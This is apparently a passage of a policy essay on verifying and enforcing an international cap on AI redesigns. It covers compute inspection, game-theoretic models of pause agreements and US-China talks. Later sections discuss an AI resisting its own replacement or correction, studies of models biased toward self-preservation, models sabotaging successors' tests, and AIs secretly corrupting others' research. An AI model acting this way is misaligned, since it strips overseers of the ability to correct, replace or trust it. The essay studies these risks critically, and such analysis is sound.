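Inspectors could find out what the chips are doing by repeating some of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this that doesn't require either country to trust the other's chips. Devices on the network record what goes in and out of the machines, and the owner commits to these records before knowing which ones inspectors will choose. Inspectors then pick some at random and re-run the work on isolated machines to see whether the results match.

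If a fraction f of the recorded work is not what the owner claims, and inspectors check n random samples, they find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This method suits a redesign cap particularly well because the owner is supposed to run the same system for years. Inspectors could rerun old requests on the stored original, with any declared updates added, and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If the owner had secretly switched to a successor, the answers would probably differ.

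Limiting the speed of connections between chips could also help. Large training runs need chips to exchange a lot of data, so slower connections could block those runs while still letting people use existing models. *Mechanisms to Verify* considers this promising and probably feasible with existing technology, but warns of many drawbacks.

| Method | Training run that starts too early | Redesign reported as an update | Secret successor in use |
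|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Show whether a site has enough chips | Show nothing | Show nothing |
| Power monitoring | May reveal an undeclared data centre | Shows nothing | Shows nothing by itself |
| Limits on connections | Make a large run harder | Make heavy retraining harder | Have little effect |
| Re-running sampled work | Likely to reveal it at a declared site | Shows how much computing the change used | Likely to reveal it at a declared site |
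| On-site inspection | May find records or witnesses | Can compare the system with the original | May find usage logs or witnesses |

All these methods work best at sites that inspectors know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main problems. No number of clean inspections can prove that there isn't a hidden data centre breaching the cap. The report also describes a trade-off between transparency and security, since inspectors who see enough to rule out a forbidden run may also see military secrets.

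### Why small breaches get harder to see

Better training methods let developers achieve the same result with less computing. Suppose a new frontier model needs 100,000 chips when the treaty begins, and better methods and hardware together cut that number by two-thirds each year. After five years, a country could train an equally capable model with about 400 chips.

Inspectors would ideally ignore data centres too small for frontier training, because there are so many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that inspectors may be unable to exempt even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips. A government could also split a large training run across several sites that each look harmless.

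A treaty could try to slow improvements in methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting training runs and banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new methods could weaken it. The research ban would be difficult to enforce because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre.

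### Why a rival needs 12 months to close a six-month lead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier development. A pause is stricter than a redesign cap, but countries under a cap are in much the same position between permitted redesigns.

The model starts with computing power, K, which doubles every six months:

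K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt)

Here t is time in months and g is the growth rate. The leading country's capability, F, then improves at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research and φ(F) is how productive that research is with models of capability F. Gan sets ε at one half, so a country needs four times as much research computing to go twice as fast. F runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research is ten times as productive at the top of this scale as at the bottom.

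The follower starts six months behind and improves in two ways:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods to followers through publication, copying, staff moves or theft. In Gan's example, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so the follower has less and less to copy once the leader stops.

A simplified version with constant research speeds shows why this matters. Call the gap 100 units, and suppose the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month while diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap. At first, the follower gains 16.7 units a month, which would close the whole gap in six months. But after six months it still has 31 units to go and is gaining only 7.5 a month, so it needs about six months more. The general formula for catch-up time, meaning how long a follower needs to reach the level of a leader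 that has stopped, is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap when the leader stops and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

Gan assumes the 12 months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, and calculates that diffusion would have to supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

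### What the leader gains by stopping alone

The leader can therefore stop alone for at most 12 months without losing first place. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader stops alone for 12 months and concentrates on safety research, and to 27% if both stop for 12 months. But a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

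These figures are based on the assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale somehow ends the danger from the follower. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it also reaches the top, the chance of catastrophe is 94% after a 12-month pause by the leader and 79% after a 24-month joint pause.

Gan also tests a waiting period, a rule that makes researchers use an AI model from several months earlier. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75% to 68% if there is no rival, but raises the global chance from 80% to 87% if a rival is racing. The rule slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, which gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous models with less safety research behind them. The result depends on the follower racing whatever the leader does, so it isn't an argument against a waiting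 period that both countries adopt.

### Why the response window shrinks

Once both countries have stopped, either could break the agreement by advancing in secret, which is called a breakout. The response window is the time the other country has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. If the follower breaks out, Gan sets the window equal to the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme.

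The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it takes less time to close the gap.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monthly detection rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% |
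| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% |

The detection rates come from a game like the ones between two developers, with inspections added. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both hold back, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. To get 2.5, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 point and control over AI is worth 4, and that each country expects half of those 4 points. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and 0.2 points deducted for pausing, the payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

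If inspectors detect a breakout at a monthly rate m, they catch it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then resumes development, and both get 1.0. Compared with racing, a successful breakout is worth 2.2 points more and cooperation 1.5 points more. Holding back is therefore at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w

or about 0.383/w. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m for each country. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 points more than racing, neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 5.6% a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

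| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has equal computing power and copies nothing | Never |

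Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. Gan assumes it cuts the 10% risk to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and lets both countries spend more on monitoring. The model stops applying at 31.8 months because the 36-month pause would then end before a secret programme could catch up.

These dates are illustrative. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and nobody knows what monitoring would cost. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, but in Gan's simulation a leader that ignored the breakout and waited the full 36 months would still reach the top of the scale first.

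The model's standard of deterrence may also be too weak for governments. At the start of the pause, the monitoring it requires would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That would make cheating unattractive on average, but a country might not accept a 68% chance that a rival's breakout would succeed. To reduce that chance to 10%, inspectors would need a detection rate of about 19% a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

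### Would a scheduled redesign reset the clock?

Gan does not model a redesign cap, so the effect of one has to be inferred from the equations. A scheduled redesign helps if it comes before a secret programme can catch up, because the leader will then resume development in time even if inspectors find nothing. Under a two-year cap, this would be true from about month 16, while the agreement can hold until month 18.9. On Gan's baseline numbers, the longest workable interval would be about 26 months, and a ten-year cap would fail.

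The redesign would not fully restore the follower's original catch-up time, however, because both countries would keep the chips they had added. If the gap in capability was the same after a redesign in month 24, the follower's catch-up time at the start of the next interval would be 5.7 months or less, already below the 6.9 months the agreement needs.

The leader could regain a 12-month window only by widening its lead during the redesign. This might partly happen in Gan's model, where the leader's research is much faster than the follower's. But the follower would have to agree to fall further behind, and it would have little reason to. Limiting the number of new chips would work better. If computing power stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time under the equations would be no shorter in year ten than in year one, though better training methods could still shorten it.

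### Plan A

The most detailed design for such a treaty is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. During the pause, both declare their computing power, train models only in audited data centres and make their research transparent.

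Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a plan to track chips from the factory onwards. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, explain that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did. About 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Building the verification technology would take one or two years, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

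Kokotajlo's team expects that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones, which is plausible while the open projects are advancing. During a pause, however, the secret project only has to surpass a model that isn't improving. If 1% of the world's computing power stayed hidden and the total doubled every six months, the hidden part would equal the world's entire starting total after 40 months.

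The planned five-year pause is about three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Whether it could last would depend on cheap monitoring, matched safety research or slower growth in computing power.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but contains no procedures for making decisions. A redesign cap would leave less to decide, because the treaty would fix the date of the next permitted training run. But Plan A limits how capable models become, not how often developers replace them, so its inspectors would need a separate rule for counting redesigns.

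The plan's supporters put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did.

### Responding to a breach

In Gan's model, the only response to a breach is to resume development. A country can do this without anyone else's agreement, but doing so ends the restraint the treaty was supposed to protect. The threat to resume deters cheating only if the other country believes it. A country that thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe may prefer to stay paused even after its rival cheats.

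Gan shows that if the game uses the simulation's 80% risk instead of its own milder figures, the leader would not carry out its threat to race during the first six months of the pause. By then, safety research would have made a race less dangerous, and so the threat more believable. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Sanctions are less drastic. The most obvious is to stop selling chips to the country that cheated, though it would keep the chips it already had. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3. Halving diffusion, for instance through better protection against theft, lengthens it to 14.9. Chip sanctions will also weaken if China succeeds in making its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had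 ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind" (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

A government could also sabotage the forbidden programme by hacking or bombing its data centre. This might work faster than sanctions, and the threat alone might deter a breach. But the cheating country could treat the attack as the start of a war, and it might already have copied the new model's parameters elsewhere. The attack could also disrupt hospitals or banks that rely on the same data centre. Even preparing for sabotage is dangerous, because a government that breaks into a rival's networks in advance appears to be planning an attack. Inspections could add to the danger by giving each side a list of targets.

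The greatest danger of a quick response is acting on a false alarm. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a country cheats, inspectors detect 90% of real breaches, and they raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without a breach. Only about 27% of alarms would then be real. Gan's model leaves out false alarms.

A treaty could reduce this danger by setting out steps in advance. After an alarm, the accused country might have a week to admit inspectors to the suspected site and would have to stop all training there in the meantime. If it refused, the others could prepare to resume development and cut off chip sales. They would have to work quickly. If detection took five months, the dispute took two and restarting development took one, the leader would use eight of the 8.6 months available in the middle of Gan's two-year example.

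### US-China talks in December 2026

The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about limiting training. In September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

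A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

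Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it.

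Three days before the meeting, the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

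Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He points out that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Still, the incident channel could help a later treaty by giving each government a quick way to ask about a suspicious training run before accusing the other of cheating.

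### Countries outside the treaty

Plan A would include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. This is more practical than waiting for every government to sign, since a country with no advanced chips can't train a frontier model. But the members would have to control sales to outsiders and keep checking what those outsiders built.

An outsider that only copies is a limited threat. In Gan's equations, a follower with no research of its own would close 72% of the gap with a paused leader in one year and 92% in two, but would never pass it. An outsider with its own researchers could eventually pass the leader, and it might start with a downloaded open-weight model. Treaty members would therefore have to decide whether their companies could keep publishing such models.

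Members will not keep to the cap indefinitely while an outsider overtakes them, so the treaty would need an escalator clause, like those in the naval treaties, that lets members exceed the cap under strict conditions.

### How long a treaty could last

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates that computing nobody can track will become feasible in about ten years. If that estimate is right, a treaty that relies on counting chips could cover one ten-year interval between redesigns, but not a century of such intervals. Governments would have to replace the treaty's methods as training became cheaper, and nobody knows whether they would find new ones that worked.

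A short-term, renewable treaty therefore seems better than a permanent one. At each renewal, members could require inspectors to visit smaller data centres, tighten the limit on chips and shorten the time allowed for answering an accusation. Gan suggests that repeated renewal might also support cooperation, as repeated play can between two developers.

The treaty would also need a notice period for withdrawal. A country that could leave overnight might train a new model before anyone responded, so the cap and inspections should stay in force during the notice period, which should be at least as long as the other members need to respond. This would not prevent a determined government from leaving, but the others would have time to prepare.

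## Whether the AI system could enforce the cap itself

Human inspectors would find a cap harder to enforce as training became cheaper and easier to hide. An AI system could take over some of the enforcement. It could decline to design its own successor without needing power over anyone else. It could also find and stop other people's attempts to build new systems, but that might require a great deal of power.

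### Why an AI system might not build a successor

Many accounts of AI risk assume that a system able to improve itself would do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason, which is that being smarter probably helps you achieve more of whatever you want.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from similar premises and reaches the opposite conclusion. Salib, a law professor, argues that a system that can't make its successor share its goals has the same reason to avoid building one as people have to avoid building superhuman AI. The successor might compete with it for resources or destroy it. (Salib uses words such as "fear" for convenience and makes no claim about what AI systems feel.)

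Suppose an AI system that makes paper clips builds a more capable one with the same goal. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two are rivals. Sharing a single reward might not help, because systems can learn goals that differ from what their training rewarded. The first system may have learned to value bending wire, since that was how it earned rewards. Its successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and learn to value casting. The original system would then consider its successor a failure, even though a person who wanted paper clips would be pleased.

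Researchers have seen this kind of mistake in practice. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI system earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were always scarce in training, so it learned to collect every key it saw. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

According to Salib, whether a system refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest and alignment is hardest. If that is right, systems would stop improving themselves at about human level until they had solved alignment, and people would have time to solve it first.

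When Salib was writing, GPT-4 was one of the best models and was not yet very good at AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, and progress showed no sign of levelling off. This shows that a model can do much of the work on its successors without refusing to continue. It doesn't refute Salib, whose argument is about systems that pursue their own goals and can act on them.

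### Self-modification, alignment and rivals

A system might avoid the problem by modifying itself instead of building a separate successor. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, replied that the danger is the same, because the modified system might no longer share the original's goals. It would then want to keep its new goals, so it might refuse to change back. A careful system could test a modified copy on an isolated machine while the original stayed in control, but that would protect the original only if the tests could detect altered goals.

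Some improvements, such as a move to slightly faster chips, will probably leave a system's goals unchanged. Salib accepts this but thinks such safe improvements are less likely to bring large gains in ability. He suggests that "self-improvement" should mean changes that could plausibly alter a system's goals in unplanned ways. A redesign cap needs a similar definition of "redesign".

A system that could reliably align its successors would have no reason to avoid building them. Salib thinks systems are unlikely to have this ability at first, because most of the capable systems someone could build would not be aligned. If alignment were easier than building capable systems, he argues, people would probably have solved it already. But a system might build a successor without fully solving alignment if the likely benefits were large enough.

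Suppose a successor has a probability s of sharing the system's goals and would then achieve g times as much as the original. If the system declines to build one, there is a probability r that a rival's system will displace it. A future controlled by a system with different goals counts for nothing. The system then does better by building a successor when

s × g > 1 − r

If a successor has a 60% chance of sharing the AI system's goals and would achieve only as much as the current system, the system should not build it when the chance of being displaced by a rival is 20%. If the chance of displacement rises to 50%, it should build. It should also build if there is no rival but the successor would achieve twice as much. If the successor would achieve ten times as much and the chance of displacement is 20%, even a 9% chance that the successor shares its goals is enough to justify building.

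The argument for holding back is therefore strongest for a system with a limited task and few rivals. A system that keeps a power grid running may gain little from a much more capable successor, because once the power supply is reliable there is little left to improve. If g is 1.1 and r is 20%, it should build the successor only if it is at least 73% confident in it. A system that tries to make as many paper clips as possible would accept much worse odds.

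Salib thinks AI systems might escape a race by cooperating better than people do. They could show each other their code, or an exact copy could predict what the original would do. There might also be very few systems capable of self-improvement at first. But showing code helps only if the other system can work out what it does, and a trained model's goals are spread across billions of parameters. Working out those goals would require much of the same understanding that the systems lack when they try to align a successor.

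Rivalry may also favour systems that don't care much what their successors value. Suppose designing a successor takes nine months, and a careful system spends another three months checking its values. In nine years, a line of careful systems completes nine redesigns and a careless line completes 12. If each redesign raises ability by 20%, the careless line ends up about 73% more capable.

A patient system might try to copy the winning strategy by gathering resources first and pursuing its own values later. But its values would have to survive every redesign it needed to keep up, and checking that they do slows it down. A system that only wants powerful successors can skip most of these checks, though not all, because successors with very different aims might stop passing on power. Competition therefore probably favours some checking, but less than a careful owner would want. The pressure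 to check less should be strongest while there are new designs to exploit and weaken once progress levels off.

### Holding back and accepting correction

An AI system can refuse to design its successor and still let people switch it off. Its owner could then hire engineers or use another company's model to design the next system, so the refusal would do little to stop a determined owner. To enforce the cap, the system would also have to resist being replaced, for instance by keeping control of the grid until the cap allowed a redesign. But then nobody could correct it if its values had been wrong from the start or had changed while it was in use.

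If an AI system enforced the cap by refusing all replacement and repair, the harm would depend on how well people could otherwise repair mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the original system has a serious flaw in its values that testers missed. If it refuses all changes and its values do not otherwise change, there is a 95% chance that it has the intended values for the whole century. If people redesign it every ten years, with a 1% risk of introducing a serious flaw each time, and repair nothing, the chance is about 86%. If they find and repair nine in ten of these flaws, including any original one, the chance rises to about 98.5%.

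In this example, a system that refuses replacement does better only if people would repair less than about two-thirds of the failures. If people are that bad at finding flaws, they should also doubt that they got the original system right. The usual 5% estimate would then be too low, which would make locking the system in place harder to justify.

An owner could avoid some of the conflict by keeping shutdown separate from replacement. Authorised staff could switch off the grid system at any time, but an independent enforcer would hold the credentials that a new system needs to operate the grid. If staff shut down a dangerous system, engineers might have to run the grid by hand until the enforcer approved a successor. The system would not need to resist anyone, and people could still correct it, but humans would have to do most of the enforcement.

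### What models do when someone proposes to replace them

A model may not give honest advice about its own replacement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models on 1,000 invented software upgrades. Each scenario gave test scores for a system in use and a possible replacement, whose average score was up to five percentage points higher. Every model judged each upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement, and Migliarini and colleagues counted how often it favoured the system it was playing.

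Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored whichever role it was assigned, the system in use or its replacement, in 3.5% of scenarios, and a version of Grok 4 Fast without reasoning did so in 77.7%. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also argue against its assigned role just as often, which almost never happened. Models playing the system in use often invented switching costs or operational risks, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

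The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better, because the models could more easily argue against a small improvement. More reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, was 69.8% with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model also reduced the bias, while describing it as a competitor increased it. Newer models weren't always less biased. The rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2.

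These results don't prove that the models had a lasting aim to survive. A model told that it was the replacement argued for replacing the old system, so it may have been taking the side it was given. But a model in service is always the existing system, so its owner would still receive advice biased against replacing it. The study also measured recommendations, not attempts to prevent an upgrade.

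Researchers disagree about whether AI agents have acted to preserve themselves. Migliarini and colleagues note that Schlatter and colleagues reported an instance of AI agents resisting shutdown in 2025. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that conflicting instructions, rather than an aim of self-preservation, might explain the behaviour.

A model may resist different changes depending on what it was trained to regard as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained versions of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues each. Some versions learned that "I" meant their parameters, and others that it meant the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, plans or value judgments. Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve or reject proposals to end one of these things while leaving the others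 alone.

The table gives the average rise in rejections when a proposal would end what the model had learned to identify with. The last column is an inference about what this might mean for a capped system.

| What "I" meant | Rise in rejections, percentage points | Possible effect under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| The running process | 52 | Resists even a restart |
| The parameters | 45 | Resists security retraining as well as redesign |
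| The model family | 27 | Accepts a successor from the same family but resists ending the line |
| The preferences | 24 | Resists correction of its values |
| The goal | 8 | Accepts a new system with the same goal but resists a change of goal |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the trained models became more willing to approve changes to things they didn't identify with, so they had not become more resistant to change in general. Those trained to identify with their parameters approved 74% of handovers to an identical copy but only 18% of handovers to an unrelated model. When the trained models had control over a successor, they tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

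None of the five versions of this training matches what an owner would need to enforce a cap, which is a system that declines early redesigns and still accepts repairs. The tests were also artificial, since the models chose between written options and learned that both choices would work equally well. A real successor would usually be more capable, and Hao and Ho's results don't show how much that would weaken the resistance.

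Self-preserving advice could be hard to recognise because many of its arguments are also good reasons for a cap. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to argue against shutdown or replacement by pointing to lost context, working relationships and unfinished work. An auditing model tested them in 36 scenarios of up to eight turns each. In one, a university help-desk assistant clearly argued that it should be kept during an account migration, but did not refuse or deceive anyone. A ministry's staff might make the same points about a system they trusted.

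A model might also influence the tests that compare it with its successor. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists behaviours that testers should watch for, including sabotaging a successor's deployment and making the successor look inferior. The old model should therefore not be the only judge of whether the new one is ready, even though it may know the job best.

### An AI system that stops others

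One system's decision not to improve itself has little effect if its rivals don't do the same. Salib suggests that the first few systems able to improve themselves might also prevent people from building better ones. They could corrupt research data, add bugs to code, damage hardware or produce false results that mislead researchers. They would have another reason to do this, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

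Such secret sabotage might prevent a catastrophe, but it would be a terrible way to enforce a redesign cap. Nobody would have agreed to the rule, and researchers couldn't tell whether the enforcer had caused an experiment to fail. A system capable of this could just as easily sabotage an attempt to correct it. A government that wanted an AI enforcer would have to give it authority publicly and explain which systems it could stop.

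The most powerful AI enforcer would be a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively control the main features of its domain. It could be a world government or a superintelligent machine. Such a machine might go almost unnoticed in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. A limit on AI redesigns could be one of these conditions.

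A singleton could end an arms race because no independent rival would be left to break the rule. Bostrom points out that it could contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, so it would not need to run everything or make every society alike. He thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that the singleton might then be permanently stable.

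Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might build a lasting institution around AI. They would write a constitution, then train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand it and give the system the goal of enforcing it. They would also give the system enough power to do so and keep copies of its parameters in several places. As later versions learned and changed, people could reload the original to check that those versions still followed the constitution.

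Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution of this kind could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself against outside threats. Such an agreement would go far beyond a treaty that members can leave after a notice period.

Reloading the original would let an institution compare later versions with a fixed baseline, much as testers could for an ordinary capped system. This works only if the original can understand the versions it is checking. A much more capable version may learn to give answers that satisfy the original while hiding what has changed.

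### The problem of an ageing enforcer

An enforcer that follows its own redesign cap has to find and stop systems that may be newer than itself. It might manage this for a time by having much more computing power. Let R be its advantage over the largest hidden project, and suppose that better methods let the hidden project do m times as much with the same computers each year. If the enforcer's own methods and its advantage in computing stay the same, the hidden project catches up after

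L = ln R / ln m

years. The table gives the result for two rates of improvement.

| Enforcer's computing advantage | Hidden project's methods double yearly | Hidden project's methods triple yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 million times | 20 years | 12.6 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing could sustain the cap for only about two or three more years, so resources alone can't sustain it for a century if methods keep improving this quickly. Even these figures may be too high, because they are based on treating many old systems as equal to fewer better ones, and a new system might devise a deception that no number of old ones would notice.

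The enforcer would become outdated much more slowly if it prevented most outside research. If hidden developers' methods improved by only 10% a year, a 100-fold advantage would last about 48 years. If AI ability levelled off, the enforcer might never lose its lead. Installing the enforcer while it is clearly ahead would therefore help, as would acting against forbidden training before it produces a working system. Until then, the enforcer only has to outwit the people involved and the permitted systems helping them.

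Stopping a run in time would be easier for an enforcer with a monopoly on computing power. It could own the large data centres and refuse to run forbidden training, or control the factories that make advanced chips. But as training methods improved, smaller computers could do the forbidden training. In the treaty example, a frontier model needs 100,000 chips at first, but an equally capable model would need only about two after ten years. The enforcer would then have to monitor private computers in homes and offices too. Its monopoly would also let it cut off computing power to any business or government that displeased it.

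People could instead exempt the enforcer from the cap so it could keep up. But its values might then drift even if all other owners followed the cap. The exemption would concentrate the danger in the enforcer, where a failure would do the most harm because it has power over all the others.

A partial exemption seems better. The enforcer could use new systems to search for hidden training, but the old system would decide whether to intervene. It could demand evidence that didn't depend on trusting the newer systems, such as a chip count or power records. This would work better for a large undeclared data centre than for a disguised program on a few computers, where the old system might not understand the program or the newer systems' explanation of it.

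The owner could also schedule the enforcer's redesign a few months before everyone else's. The enforcer would then be about as new as the systems it supervised, so it would not routinely fall behind legal ones, though it could still fall behind a hidden project that ignored the schedule.

### What happens if the enforcer is wrong

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that there may be nothing outside it to correct its mistakes. A badly run country may lose people to its neighbours, copy their ideas, or fall behind and reform, but a bad singleton has no neighbours. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by preserving different societies within it, though it would have to choose to do so.

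The enforcer could cause serious harm without wanting power for itself. Suppose its founders define a redesign as any change that uses more than a third of the original training compute, and twenty years later developers can build completely new systems with a thousandth of that compute. The enforcer will miss almost every redesign if it follows the wording, but if it reinterprets the wording to fit the founders' purpose, it has begun to write its own rules. If it interprets the definition too broadly, it could block security repairs, including repairs to itself.

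The founders could let several governments switch the enforcer off together. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and in a given crisis each has a 10% chance of wrongly trying to disable the enforcer. If any one key were enough, the chance of somebody disabling it would be 41%. If it took three keys, the chance would be below 1%. If the enforcer did go wrong and each government had a 90% chance of recognising this, there would be a 99% chance that at least three acted.

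Those figures assume that the governments judge independently, but allies might act together, or the enforcer might mislead all five with the same false report. The keys would also have to work even if the enforcer opposed their use. An enforcer able to defeat any attack by a more advanced AI system might well be able to defeat a shutdown mechanism that people designed years earlier.

It would be safer for an AI system to look for forbidden training and report it to human inspectors, who would decide what to do, than to enforce the cap itself. Governments could ignore its warnings, and a slow response might let a hidden project finish. But the system would need only access to records and sensors, not control over weapons, factories or other people's computers. People could also replace it when it became too old to do the job.
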